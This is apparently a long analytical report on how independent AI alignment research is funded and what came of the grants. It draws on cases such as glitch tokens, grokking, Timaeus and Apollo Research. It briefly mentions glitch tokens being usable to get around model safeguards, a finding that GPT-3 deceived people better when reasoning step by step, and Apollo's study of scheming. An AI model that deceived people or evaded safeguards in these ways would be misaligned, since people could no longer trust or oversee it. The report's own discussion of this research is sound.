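They tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make the model repeat any normal token. On one open model they also tested almost the whole vocabulary and found 191 under-trained tokens, of which 175 (about 92%) were in that top 2%.

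Their results also support Rumbelow and Watkins's explanation:

| Model | Source of its token list | Under-trained tokens confirmed (about 1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 |
| GPT-J | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | Made from the model's own training data | 10 |
| OLMo | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

Models with borrowed token lists had many more under-trained tokens. The models differ in other ways too, but a mismatch between the two collections of text would explain this pattern.

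Others soon found uses for the tokens. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how one researcher used them to match several models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions with the base models they came from. This was possible because the instruction-trained models responded to the tokens much as their base models did.

### The grant to Leap Laboratories

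The LTFF gave Rumbelow $195,000 in March 2023, a month after the post, to start Leap Laboratories, a research organisation. Bergal and colleagues report that Matthew Gray, who assessed the application, was excited mainly by the strength of the glitch token research. Gray also thought the field needed methods that work on any type of model, and liked that others could easily verify and replicate interpretability results. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* records a separate grant of $230,000, made mainly on the advice of an outside expert.

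In its launch post, *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, the company promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would produce readable explanations of what a model had learned. Rumbelow planned to sell such tools to pay for long-term research. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's summary of the grant, *Jessica Rumbelow*, lists the company's launch as the grant's outcome.

Leap Laboratories later turned to scientific discovery. Its profile for The AI Conference describes a method for any field, starting with agricultural biology and materials science. The change of purpose was only partial, since Leap traces its origins to Rumbelow's earlier work on medical images, where she found that her models had sometimes learned things she didn't know. But if Leap's main product is new knowledge about crops and batteries, it contributes much less to alignment than the funders hoped.

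The grant comes close to Sempere's suggestion of paying people who have already shown they can do the work. Rumbelow had shown that she could find surprising behaviour in language models. Running a company that has to make money from interpretability is a different task, and the glitch tokens were weak evidence about whether she could do it.

### How a small network learns to add

Neel Nanda's post began with grokking, a puzzle that OpenAI researchers had discovered and named. A small network trained on arithmetic quickly memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. If training continues long after that, the network abruptly starts getting the new ones right.

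In *Interlude*, Nanda describes taking time off after leaving Anthropic and "poking around at some independent research", but he does not mention a grant. He had some money to spend, since he was looking to hire a research assistant. Nanda and Lieberum published the results in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on 15 August 2022, with a notebook containing the code.

The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. The single-layer network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those training pairs early on, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

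Addition of this kind works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 o'clock is at 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network learned to do the same with sines and cosines:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle the hand turns for each unit.
2. It combines the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a matching one for the sine.
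3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, w is 30°. The answer 2 scores cos(360°) = 1, the answer 3 scores cos(330°) = 0.87 and the answer 8 scores cos(180°) = −1.

One clock is too imprecise for 113 positions. One of the network's clocks turned 14 positions per unit, so an answer that is wrong by 8 lands 8 × 14 = 112 positions away. That is almost a full circle, so the wrong answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore ran five clocks, turning 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions per unit, and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

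Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tested this explanation by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These results are much stronger evidence for the explanation than a fit to the network's activity would be.

Because the researchers understood the mechanism, they could also track how it formed during training. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the mechanism while its test scores were still poor. The scores improved suddenly only at the end, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A developer could therefore have measured steady progress before the apparent jump. This matters for safety if dangerous abilities also develop gradually before tests reveal them, but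 the measurement required a full understanding of the mechanism, which nobody has for a large language model.

### What uptake required

| | Logit lens | Glitch tokens | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support at the time | None acknowledged | A place at MATS | None mentioned |
| What others could run | A notebook on a public model | A one-line request to a chatbot | A notebook with a tiny network |
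| Who wrote the papers | Other researchers | Other researchers | Nanda and co-authors |

All three posts gave readers something they could try the same day and concerned things that machine learning researchers already cared about. Nanda credits some of his success to choosing, partly by accident, a problem that interested people outside interpretability. Turner's team wrote their own paper on activation addition, but this step was not always necessary, because other researchers would write a paper if they could build on the idea.

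Nanda and colleagues posted their paper in January 2023, five months after the forum version, and presented it that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, which listed it among its top 25% of papers. In a later review of the post, Nanda wrote that peer review had made the writing and experiments much clearer and the work easier to cite. It also moved some of the more interesting speculation into an appendix. He found the process tedious and credited his co-author Lawrence Chan with almost all of that work. He guessed that academic publication accounted for less than half of the benefit in drawing people into the field, and thought attention on Twitter had mattered much more.

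Forum readers also did some reviewing. One argued that grokking was merely a product of the training algorithm Nanda had used, but withdrew the argument in January 2023 after finding a mistaken assumption in it.

Later papers generally credit the posts but sometimes omit the authors' names. Land and Bartolo cite Rumbelow and Watkins by name, as does *AnomaLLMy* (2024), which searches for glitch tokens in models that outsiders can only query. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the post by title and web address, with no authors. The Bau Lab's course attributes the logit lens to "an anonymous blog post". Such omissions matter little to a pseudonymous blogger, but they could hurt a grantee whose next funder or employer counts citations.

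### How typical these posts are

The best statistical study of forum research is Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), *Understanding AI alignment research*. They used software to group 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv by the similarity of their titles and opening text. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Most researchers had published fewer than five items, while a few had published more than 60. Wentworth and Byrnes were each among the five most prolific authors in one of the theoretical groups.

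The LTFF funded two of the authors during the study, and in June 2022 it gave a third, Jacques Thibodeau, $22,000 to continue building the dataset and a tool for alignment researchers. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and others found that about half of respondents used the Alignment Forum as their main outlet.

By this evidence, the three successful posts are unusual. All three report experiments on trained networks, whereas much of the forum is theory. But Kirchner and colleagues recorded what people published and where, and did not count citations. Their collection of papers was also incomplete for recent years, so their ratio of three posts per paper overstates the forum's share.

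There is no good count of how often academic papers cite forum posts, and existing figures are unreliable even for single posts. MATS gives 18 citations for the glitch token post. This is probably too low because automatic indexes can miss references like the one that lists no authors. MATS also lists Rumbelow under another surname, Cooper, which makes references to the post harder to match.

A proper count would start from every Alignment Forum post in a given period, including those nobody cited. Researchers would search the full text of papers for each post's title, its authors' names and pseudonyms, and its address on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and mirror sites. They would count a post and any paper it later became as one piece of work. They would then read a sample of the citations to separate papers that used an idea from those that only mentioned it, and papers by strangers from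 papers by the author's colleagues. They would also record which authors had grants at the time, to see whether funded posts did better than unfunded ones.

The search would have to cover thousands of posts. If 2% of posts reached the literature, a random sample of 300 would include only about six that did, too few to compare funded authors with unfunded ones. The three cases here don't allow that comparison either, but there is no record in any of them of the LTFF paying the author personally for the work before it appeared.

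### What citations measure

Even a perfect count might mainly show which posts suit academics' interests. Land and Bartolo's first reason for finding glitch tokens is that the tokens waste space in a model's vocabulary and slow the model down. They also mention that attackers could use the tokens to get around a model's safeguards, but a paper on efficiency would count just as much as one on safety. When a reader called the grokking analysis some of the most significant alignment work in years, Nanda replied that he would not put it in that category. He was proud to have shown that researchers could fully reverse-engineer a network, but thought people took too much interest in the particular algorithm.

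A citation is not necessarily an endorsement. For example, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is the highest-rated post listed as linking to the logit lens.

The objection goes too far if it treats academic uptake as irrelevant. A stranger who builds on a result has usually had to make it work, which is a better test than praise from a friend of the author. A method can also be useful for both machine learning and alignment research. For example, alignment researchers now use the logit lens to try to extract secrets that a model has learned to hide. Low uptake would still be weak evidence about the value of theory as specialised as Kosoy's or Wentworth's.

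Citations also don't show that developers have acted on a finding. Google's Gemma team fixed an error in its handling of tokens after Land and Bartolo reported it. But *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes glitch tokens in two leading Chinese models, found almost two years after the original post with essentially the same request to repeat a string.

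## Projects that stopped or left no visible result

Citations measure only published work, and many people who received grants for alignment research have no public output. Some of them failed, but others had different reasons for publishing nothing. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the LTFF's 327 grantees (16%) asked for no public report, according to Bergal and colleagues. They received $1.41 million, about 12% of the money, and their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with roughly $39,000 for the rest.

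Even if every public grant were judged correctly, the anonymous grants would leave the overall success rate uncertain. If half of the 275 public grants succeeded, the rate for all 327 could be from 42% to 58%, depending on how many of the anonymous grants succeeded.

Grantees who agreed to a public report may still publish nothing. Suppose half of 100 grants succeed, 80% of the successful grantees publish something, and 30% of the unsuccessful ones write up what went wrong. An evaluator would find 40 successes, 15 failures and 45 grants with no visible result. Ignoring those 45 gives a success rate of 73%, and counting them all as failures gives 40%. The six grants that Sempere could not judge created the same problem on a smaller scale.

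Researchers sometimes withhold good work on purpose. Software engineer Jay Bailey and another MATS fellow found that GPT-3 was better at deceiving people when it reasoned step by step. They wrote this up within two days, but their mentor asked them not to publish it because it might help people make models more capable. Bailey describes this in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* and adds that Apollo Research demonstrated an improved version of the idea a year later.

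Funders know more than outsiders because grantees send them progress reports, but their knowledge also has gaps. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linchuan Zhang (2023) describes an applicant who had already received LTFF funding for research but had produced no results, not even negative ones, and given no explanation.

Publishing a failed project need not take long. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) collected the abandoned projects from a sabbatical that were still instructive, mostly negative results. Other researchers could have learned what to avoid from similar notes by LTFF grantees.

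### Five accounts by people who worked alone

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) is the fullest account of a researcher giving up. rmoehn was a software developer in southern Japan who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, first as a research student at Kagoshima University and then alongside part-time work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn used the money to write programs exploring Christiano's idea of answering hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. Christiano did not continue the funding, and the LTFF and another fund turned rmoehn down.

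He blamed only himself. He had a bachelor's degree and knew too little mathematics and machine learning, and he thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results before learning the basics. Nine months later he added that he had kept changing topics and had to start from scratch each time. He also lived far from other researchers, and had wasted time until the last few months.

The LTFF paid for Bailey to study for five months, and he then won a place at MATS, as he explains in *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*. He later accepted six months' funding to work with Joseph Bloom on decision transformers. Before the project had properly started, a two-week research trial convinced him he was not suited to interpretability.

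Bailey helped by spending the rest of the project on engineering tasks and figures. As a rough illustration, he suggested that Bloom might do five times as much research as Bailey in the same time, but only twice as much engineering. Two hours of Bailey's engineering would save Bloom one hour, in which Bloom could do research that would take Bailey five hours. After the project, Bailey joined the British government task force that became the AI Security Institute.

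James Lucassen got stuck after a contract with MIRI ended. *Retrospective: 12 (sic) Months Since MIRI* describes his attempt to work out whether MIRI was right that only its own kind of research had a chance of making AI safe. He had planned to stop and reconsider after a month, but carried on for two more without setting another deadline. By the end he dreaded sitting down at his desk and avoided people because he was embarrassed by his lack of progress. He doesn't say who paid for those months, so he may not have been a grantee. He later took a job in AI security at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

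Alex Altair spent most of 2022 trying to define optimisation, which is what a system does when it pushes the world towards a particular outcome. The work began as a four-week course project. In *My first year in AI alignment*, he reports that by December it needed several more months and that his attempts to apply the ideas to other alignment problems had been inconclusive. He kept working on it, though he was unsure whether he should stop.

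Bart Bussmann's *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months in 2023 funded by the LTFF. He spent a week or two on an open problem in each of several areas of alignment, and enjoyed it enough to apply for more funding elsewhere. He didn't get it, so he signed up to deliver food to pay his rent. He stayed in the field, and in 2024 he published a new type of sparse autoencoder with Neel Nanda and another colleague.

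These five are not a representative sample. All were willing to discuss their difficulties in public, and four found a job or continued their research. When a reader thanked Bailey for countering survivorship bias, he replied that this was his main reason for writing. But people who left the field in distress are probably less likely to write about it.

Some researchers also change direction when no project has failed. Simon Skade did alignment research from February 2022 to August 2025, partly on his own, and then began advocating for international coordination on AI. He does not attribute the change to a lack of results or money.

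### Isolation and slow feedback

Lucassen's year is the best evidence that isolation did harm, because he worked both alone and around other people. In January 2024 he joined the ARENA course at LISA, a shared London office. He worked ten-hour days and enjoyed them, and explaining his half-formed ideas to others helped him turn them into a research project. A researcher from Apollo then spent a weekend helping him build a first version of the experiment.

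By the time he joined colleagues, he had also stopped demanding an immediate answer from himself and had months of thinking to draw on. Even so, he found a workable project in one month among them, after failing to find one in three months alone.

Having a supervisor seems to have mattered less than having colleagues. Bailey had a hands-on mentor at MATS, Owain Evans, but got little done there, partly because the projects were not ready when he arrived and partly because he spent time on mathematics he was never likely to excel at. He needed work that suited him, and got it by dividing tasks sensibly with Bloom.

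Slow feedback is a more serious problem for theorists than for experimenters. Altair got almost no sign of whether he was spending his time well. People who heard his ideas found no basic error in them, but nobody said they could use them. He counted the lack of praise and proven theorems as weak evidence against his work, while others kept telling him that research is hard and that he should expect few results. Going back to software appealed to rmoehn partly because he could see whether what he built worked.

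Altair could have had more feedback by publishing sooner. Readers of his year-end post said they were waiting for the rest of his work on optimisation. One was writing his own version because he found the existing material unsatisfactory, and he urged Altair to share what he had. Such feedback can show that people want an explanation, but not that it will help anyone align an AI system. It is also uncertain whether the much longer programmes of Kosoy and Byrnes will help with alignment.

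### Money, computing power and difficulty

Gaps in income reduce research time. An AI safety camp accepted rmoehn and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself while it ran. Even an established researcher can lose months this way. When Abram Demski left MIRI, he spent part of his research time applying for grants and looking for work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he invited readers to pay him through the subscription site Patreon. When a donor suggested in 2023 that the LTFF pay grants in three-month instalments, a manager objected that many grantees would spend much of that time looking for jobs.

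Longer grants would not have solved every problem. Bailey's funding committed him to six months in a field he already knew was wrong for him, and a two-year grant might have kept him there longer. rmoehn's funding ended partly because his results were weak. More money would have given him time to study, but by his own account he would have needed to use that time differently.

None of the five mentions a lack of computing power as a reason for their difficulties. Bussmann found that writing code and running experiments took less time than he had expected, while choosing the next step and writing up took much longer. These accounts are weak evidence about the field, because people working alone choose projects they can afford. Someone who wanted to train a large model would probably have looked for a job at a company instead.

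It is harder to test whether the problems were too difficult for anyone. Lucassen's question had no natural end, since he could always read one more argument in MIRI's favour. He concluded that researchers should limit the effort they spend understanding a view, and then be allowed to call it nonsense and move on. Altair's subject was better defined, but an experienced team might also have spent a year on it without a useful result. But rmoehn and Bailey struggled with work that others were doing successfully at the time, so difficulty alone cannot explain their cases.

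### Adverse selection

A different explanation is that grants go to weaker researchers because organisations have already hired the stronger ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, argued in *Some advice on independent research* that institutions have a reason to hire anyone who can construct a good research agenda, and that someone not yet skilled enough to be hired may not do well alone. He still thought independent work made sense for people who were between jobs, learning new skills or pursuing a topic that no organisation covered.

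The accounts only partly support the argument. Ought decided against hiring rmoehn, and two funds later came to a similar view. But Apollo turned Bailey down late in its hiring process, and the British government hired him soon afterwards. Lucassen had worked for MIRI before he got stuck. Alignment organisations were also growing slowly, so they had to reject people who were good enough. A rejection is therefore some evidence about an applicant, but weaker evidence than it would be in a field with plenty of jobs.

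Zhang's post concerns the next stage, when one funder considers people whom another has refused. When a well-known project still has no money, established funders have often examined it and found a problem that they cannot discuss in public. A new donor who doesn't know this may see the project as a bargain. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, but more slowly. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

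Zhang's anonymised examples include an academic who presented a common line of research as new and applicants with signs of plagiarism or faked data. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list is that the LTFF had funded the person before and thought the results mediocre. Zhang chose the cases partly because they illustrate risks, altered some details and merged others, so they cannot show how often rejected projects turn out badly. In one case, another funder paid for the project while Zhang was still looking into some minor worries, none of which came true.

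A commenter from Manifund replied that funders should care more about missing a great project than about paying for bad ones. He imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest achieve nothing. Funding them all yields 1,000 − 400 = 600. Ignoring the money saved by funding fewer projects, a funder that avoids every harmful project does better only if it still has more than a 60% chance of picking the great one. But if two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything yields −1,000, and careful screening is essential.

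The commenter suspected that the first case is closer to reality. A person studying alone can usually do little harm, which favours taking the chance. However, this calculation leaves out the effect on the grantees, and a failed year can set them back even if the funder can easily afford it.

### Whether a doctorate is safer

Defenders of independent research argue that a doctorate can waste just as much talent and takes five to ten times as long. Habryka was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. He did not think the risk grew in proportion to the time, though, because many students leave once they see that a doctorate doesn't suit them.

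Doctoral completion rates are low enough to take this argument seriously. The Council of Graduate Schools (2008), in *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition*, found that about 57% of doctoral students at the North American universities it studied had finished within ten years, and about 55% in mathematics and the physical sciences. Bolotnyy, Basilico and Barreira (2022), in *Graduate Student Mental Health*, surveyed economics students at leading American departments. About a quarter of respondents had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, more than twice the rate in the general population.

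Nobody has collected comparable figures for independent alignment researchers, so it is impossible to say whether independent research or a doctorate is safer for the people who choose it. Independent research is quicker to test, since ten people can each try it for six months in the time one student spends on a five-year doctorate. But a student normally has a supervisor, classmates and several years of funding, and leaves with a qualification that employers outside alignment recognise. The gap rmoehn most regretted was between what he knew with a bachelor's degree and what a doctoral graduate knows.

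### Offices, peer groups and fiscal sponsors

Shared offices have the best evidence in their favour, though all of it is self-reported by researchers. Bussmann worked at home for the first month of his trial and at a local effective altruism office for the second. He said the office made a lot of difference, because colleagues made him take breaks, gave him quick feedback and shared his frustrations. By then he also had a month's experience, which may explain some of the improvement. A funder could have tested this properly by offering desks to half of its grantees in one city, chosen at random.

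Altair, who has a lifelong attention problem, paid graduate students the minimum wage to sit beside him and do their own work. He spent about a fifth of the time talking through his problems with them. This helped him more than anything else he had tried, and the main limit was finding people for enough hours. He later gathered collaborators by starting a fellowship. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, its first three months went well enough for him to extend it by four months.

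Peer groups that meet only online may help less. From October 2019, rmoehn organised a remote writing group for alignment researchers, but it did not give him the relationships he needed to win another grant. Participants have given stronger endorsements to programmes that offer more than company. Lucassen led two projects through SPAR, which found him several capable assistants, and he thought he managed the second much better than the first. In *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*, a neuroscientist who left academia for AI safety credits the support of PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields.

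A fiscal sponsor administers a grant for somebody else, as Lightcone Infrastructure does for Wentworth and Lorell. It can take over much of the work on accounts, taxes and social insurance that rmoehn had to handle himself as a freelancer. None of the five researchers mentions having a sponsor, and one that only handled paperwork would not have given Lucassen or Altair anyone to talk to.

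## The funding squeeze of 2023 and the new channels

Bart Bussmann's grant ended in 2023, when it was hard to find another. The crypto exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion a year. Many projects lost their funder while demand for grants was rising. Bergal and colleagues report that applications to the LTFF rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Much of this growth came before FTX failed, so the collapse made an existing shortage worse.

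The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. By the managers' own ratings, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, but less than 28% of the expected value, since these were the lowest-rated grants. Even with the higher bar, more grants qualified than the fund could afford. On 3 July 2023 it had $993,000 left, about a month's spending, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar. Some applicants learned of this only from the public report. One of them commented under the fund's announcement that they had applied in late April and had received neither a rejection nor notice of a delay.

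The fund was also becoming less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million, instead of a fixed grant. EA Funds expected donors to give the LTFF about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000. The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month well, so they expected to be $640,000 a month short. Donors did not give enough to use up the whole match until December.

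| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, leaving out those rejected at first glance | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |

Managers rejected about 25% of applications at first glance in the earlier period and 19% in the later one, according to figures from Bergal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, so an increase in hopeless applications does not explain the lower acceptance rate. The bar for funding peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early 2023 level by the following spring.

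In late 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly turned down. One was for $130,000 to spend a year on independent alignment research. Another was for $50,000 to spend nine months building lie detectors for language models. The second applicant's previous LTFF grant had gone fairly well, though it was not in the top 5%, and that no longer guaranteed another grant.

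### Manifund's regranting

The Future Fund tried regranting in 2022 and considered it the most promising of its methods. Manifund revived the idea in mid-2023 with about $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. According to Manifund's review of the year on the EA Forum, five large regrantors had up to about $400,000 each, and eleven small ones had about $50,000 each.

A researcher posts a proposal on Manifund's public website, or a regrantor seeks out a researcher and suggests one. Any regrantor or member of the public can then offer money. Once the offers reach the project's minimum, Manifund approves the grant and pays it. This can be very fast because no committee has to agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the large regrantors, gave $200,000 for computing to projects supervised by the researcher Ethan Perez only a couple of days after Perez asked, and another $200,000 two months later.

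Regranting relies on experts knowing about good projects that a central fund would miss, but the most eminent regrantors were often too busy to look for them. Much of the large regrantors' money was still unspent in the last weeks of 2023, and then so many offers arrived at once that Manifund had to refuse two grants it would otherwise have approved. Joel Becker, a regrantor with a smaller budget, had expected talented friends to supply leads, but reports in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that only one grant came from asking them for recommendations.

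The method also gives one person a lot of discretion. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) reviews three grants that suited the programme poorly. One was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a writing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Hendrycks objected that the platform was a couple of weeks old and too new to judge. Richardson pointed out that a donor who wanted to support the centre could have given to it directly, but did not call the grant a bad use of money.

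### Lightspeed Grants and the S-Process

Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million on a form meant to take an hour or two. Lightspeed Grants promised most of them an answer within 60 days. Applicants with urgent requests could get an answer in 14 days from people who had their own budgets and did not need to wait for the round to finish.

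The scheme was also meant to stop funders from waiting to see whether somebody else would pay first. It used a version of the S-Process that works as follows:

1. Each evaluator estimates the value of every further dollar to each project, and the funders decide how much money each evaluator controls.
2. Software works out what each evaluator would pay for if nobody else were giving.
3. Where several evaluators would pay for the same part of a project's budget, they split the cost and get the rest of their money back.
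4. Each evaluator spends the refund on the next best use, and the software repeats the process until almost nothing is left to refund.

Suppose two funders have $50,000 each and do their own evaluating. Both think their best alternative is worth 4 points per dollar, and they value one project like this:

| Part of the project's budget | First funder, points per dollar | Second funder, points per dollar |
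|---|---|---|
| First $20,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Next $20,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Anything above $40,000 | 1 | 1 |

On its own, the first funder would give the project $40,000, and the second would give $20,000. Both want to pay for the first $20,000, so they split it, and each has $10,000 left to spend on its alternatives. The project receives $40,000, with $30,000 from the first funder and $10,000 from the second. If they had not coordinated, it might have received $60,000, including $20,000 that both thought would do more good elsewhere. It might also have received nothing, because each funder was waiting for the other.

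The second funder could still save $10,000 by pretending not to care about the project, because the first would then pay the whole $40,000, so the procedure depends on honest answers. It also favours projects that one person strongly supports, much as the LTFF tended to favour grants with one enthusiastic manager. Here the project gets its second $20,000 even though the second funder thinks that part is poor value.

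Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million. One of its evaluators found $15–20 million of grants that would have met the bar in earlier rounds of the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightspeed's final recommendations came to $9.62 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), so about a third to a half of the money this evaluator thought worth giving was never granted.

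The new channels added grant evaluators more than they added donors. Tallinn was also the largest funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round that autumn. That fund's general grant to Manifund paid for most of the small regrantors' budgets, and Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the LTFF. An applicant rejected by one of these bodies could get a second opinion from another, but if Tallinn had stopped giving, several of them would have been short of money at the same time.

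### The Nonlinear Network and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund

The Nonlinear Network let people send one application to many donors, who each decided whether to fund it. Its achievements are hard to count because the donors made the grants. It also helped other channels find and assess applicants. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports that positive feedback on Lisa Thiergart from the network's reviewers helped persuade a regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, to support a project on steering vectors. A Manifund volunteer also invited the network's top applicants to apply to Manifund.

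The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) let donors support work on AI risk without funding the LTFF's biosecurity and other projects. It had the same grantmakers and scoring system as the LTFF, so it gave applicants little of a second opinion. Its website also describes awards from before 2023, such as a 2022 stipend for Marius Hobbhahn, so its own contribution is hard to separate from the LTFF's.

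### From a six-month project to Resolution

The best-known grant of that summer went to Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues, who wanted to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, an approach they called developmental interpretability. Most interpretability researchers examine a finished network, but Hoogland's team planned to look for phase transitions, points at which the network changes suddenly, and examine the network at each one.

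The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen n examples. Such a learner prefers the type of solution with the lowest value of, approximately,

F = n × L + λ × log n

L is the average error per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 2, while a complicated one has L = 0.49 and λ = 10. With little data, the simple solution has the lower F. Compared with the simple solution, the complicated one's accuracy lowers F by 0.01 × n, while its complexity raises F by 8 × log n. The reduction overtakes the increase at about 7,100 examples, when the learner should switch to the complicated solution.

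Developers do not train networks in exactly this way, so the team had to find out whether real networks behave similarly. They proposed on Manifund to spend six months looking for transitions in small models whose internal structure researchers already partly understood. They had no other funding but had applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Year | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
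| 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| 2023 | Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,400 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $3.5 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |

Evan Hubinger gave $100,000 of the first sum, and Abramovitch, Ryan Kidd and Rachel Weinberg gave the rest. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson considers such private knowledge the main attraction of regranting. Relying on it also favours people the funders already know, which critics of the LTFF complained about in 2019.

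The team founded a research organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023. In a later application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus told funders that the first grant had validated the approach. A reader of its launch announcement was more careful, and asked people who write about phase transitions to say whether they mean only an S-shaped curve in the training results or something more precise. The distinction matters because test scores in Nanda's grokking network jumped suddenly even though its internal progress was gradual. Timaeus later estimated learning coefficients for models with billions of parameters, so the method could at least be applied beyond the toy networks of the original proposal.

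In June 2026 Timaeus joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. In July Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It aims to use theory, experiments and heavily automated research to give developers better reasons for confidence before they build superintelligent systems.

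Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the 2023 grant as if it had been an investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's money, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, which would make the regrantors' $143,000 worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of the whole regranting programme to date.

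This estimate is too high even on its own terms. Without the conditional $52 million, it falls to about $5.2 million. The comparison with start-ups also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' shares when a company sells new ones. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the following three years, the regrantors would have kept about half of their original share (0.8³ = 0.51), reducing the $7.6 million to $3.9 million. More importantly, a large grant shows that a funder is confident in a team, but it is little evidence of whether the research has made AI safer.

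The regrantors' most plausible contribution was speed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid a few months later, and Richardson thinks it probably would have paid anyway. Hoogland agrees that the early money let the team start months sooner, but is fairly sure that a public endorsement from known experts also helped persuade later funders.

### Apollo Research

According to the ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn received $30,103 in July 2022 for nine months of independent safety research alongside a doctorate. He published several papers, then launched Apollo Research with seven other people in May 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 the next month.

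Three Manifund regrantors, Hubinger, Abramovitch and Tristan Hume, then supported Apollo. Hume cited work by Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey that had contributed to Anthropic's research on sparse autoencoders. Manifund's ledger shows total donations of $339,409, including some small later ones. The money helped, but Apollo already existed and had a much larger backer, so the regrants contributed far less to its founding than to that of Timaeus.

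Apollo's founders thought independent grants were a poor way to support a career. In their application, Manifund's *Apollo Research*, they complained that talented people had "to jump from independent grant to independent grant" and could not plan ahead, which drove away people with families, who often have more experience. Apollo now employs about forty people and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It specialises in the study of scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims. Hobbhahn's stipend fits Adam Gleave's view of such grants as temporary support, although Hobbhahn created his next job himself.

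### What became of the other grantees

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes some early successes, including $7,200 that Becker gave Rob Long in October 2023 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. Long was already a leading expert and would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

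Since Manifund chose these cases to attract donors, they say little about the typical grant. Its accounts from 2023 and later name nine individuals or informal teams who received money through the site that year for research or tools related to AI safety:

| Outcome | Recipients | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Founded or became an organisation | Hoogland's team, Long, Johnny Lin | 3 |
| Joined a government institute | Joseph Bloom | 1 |
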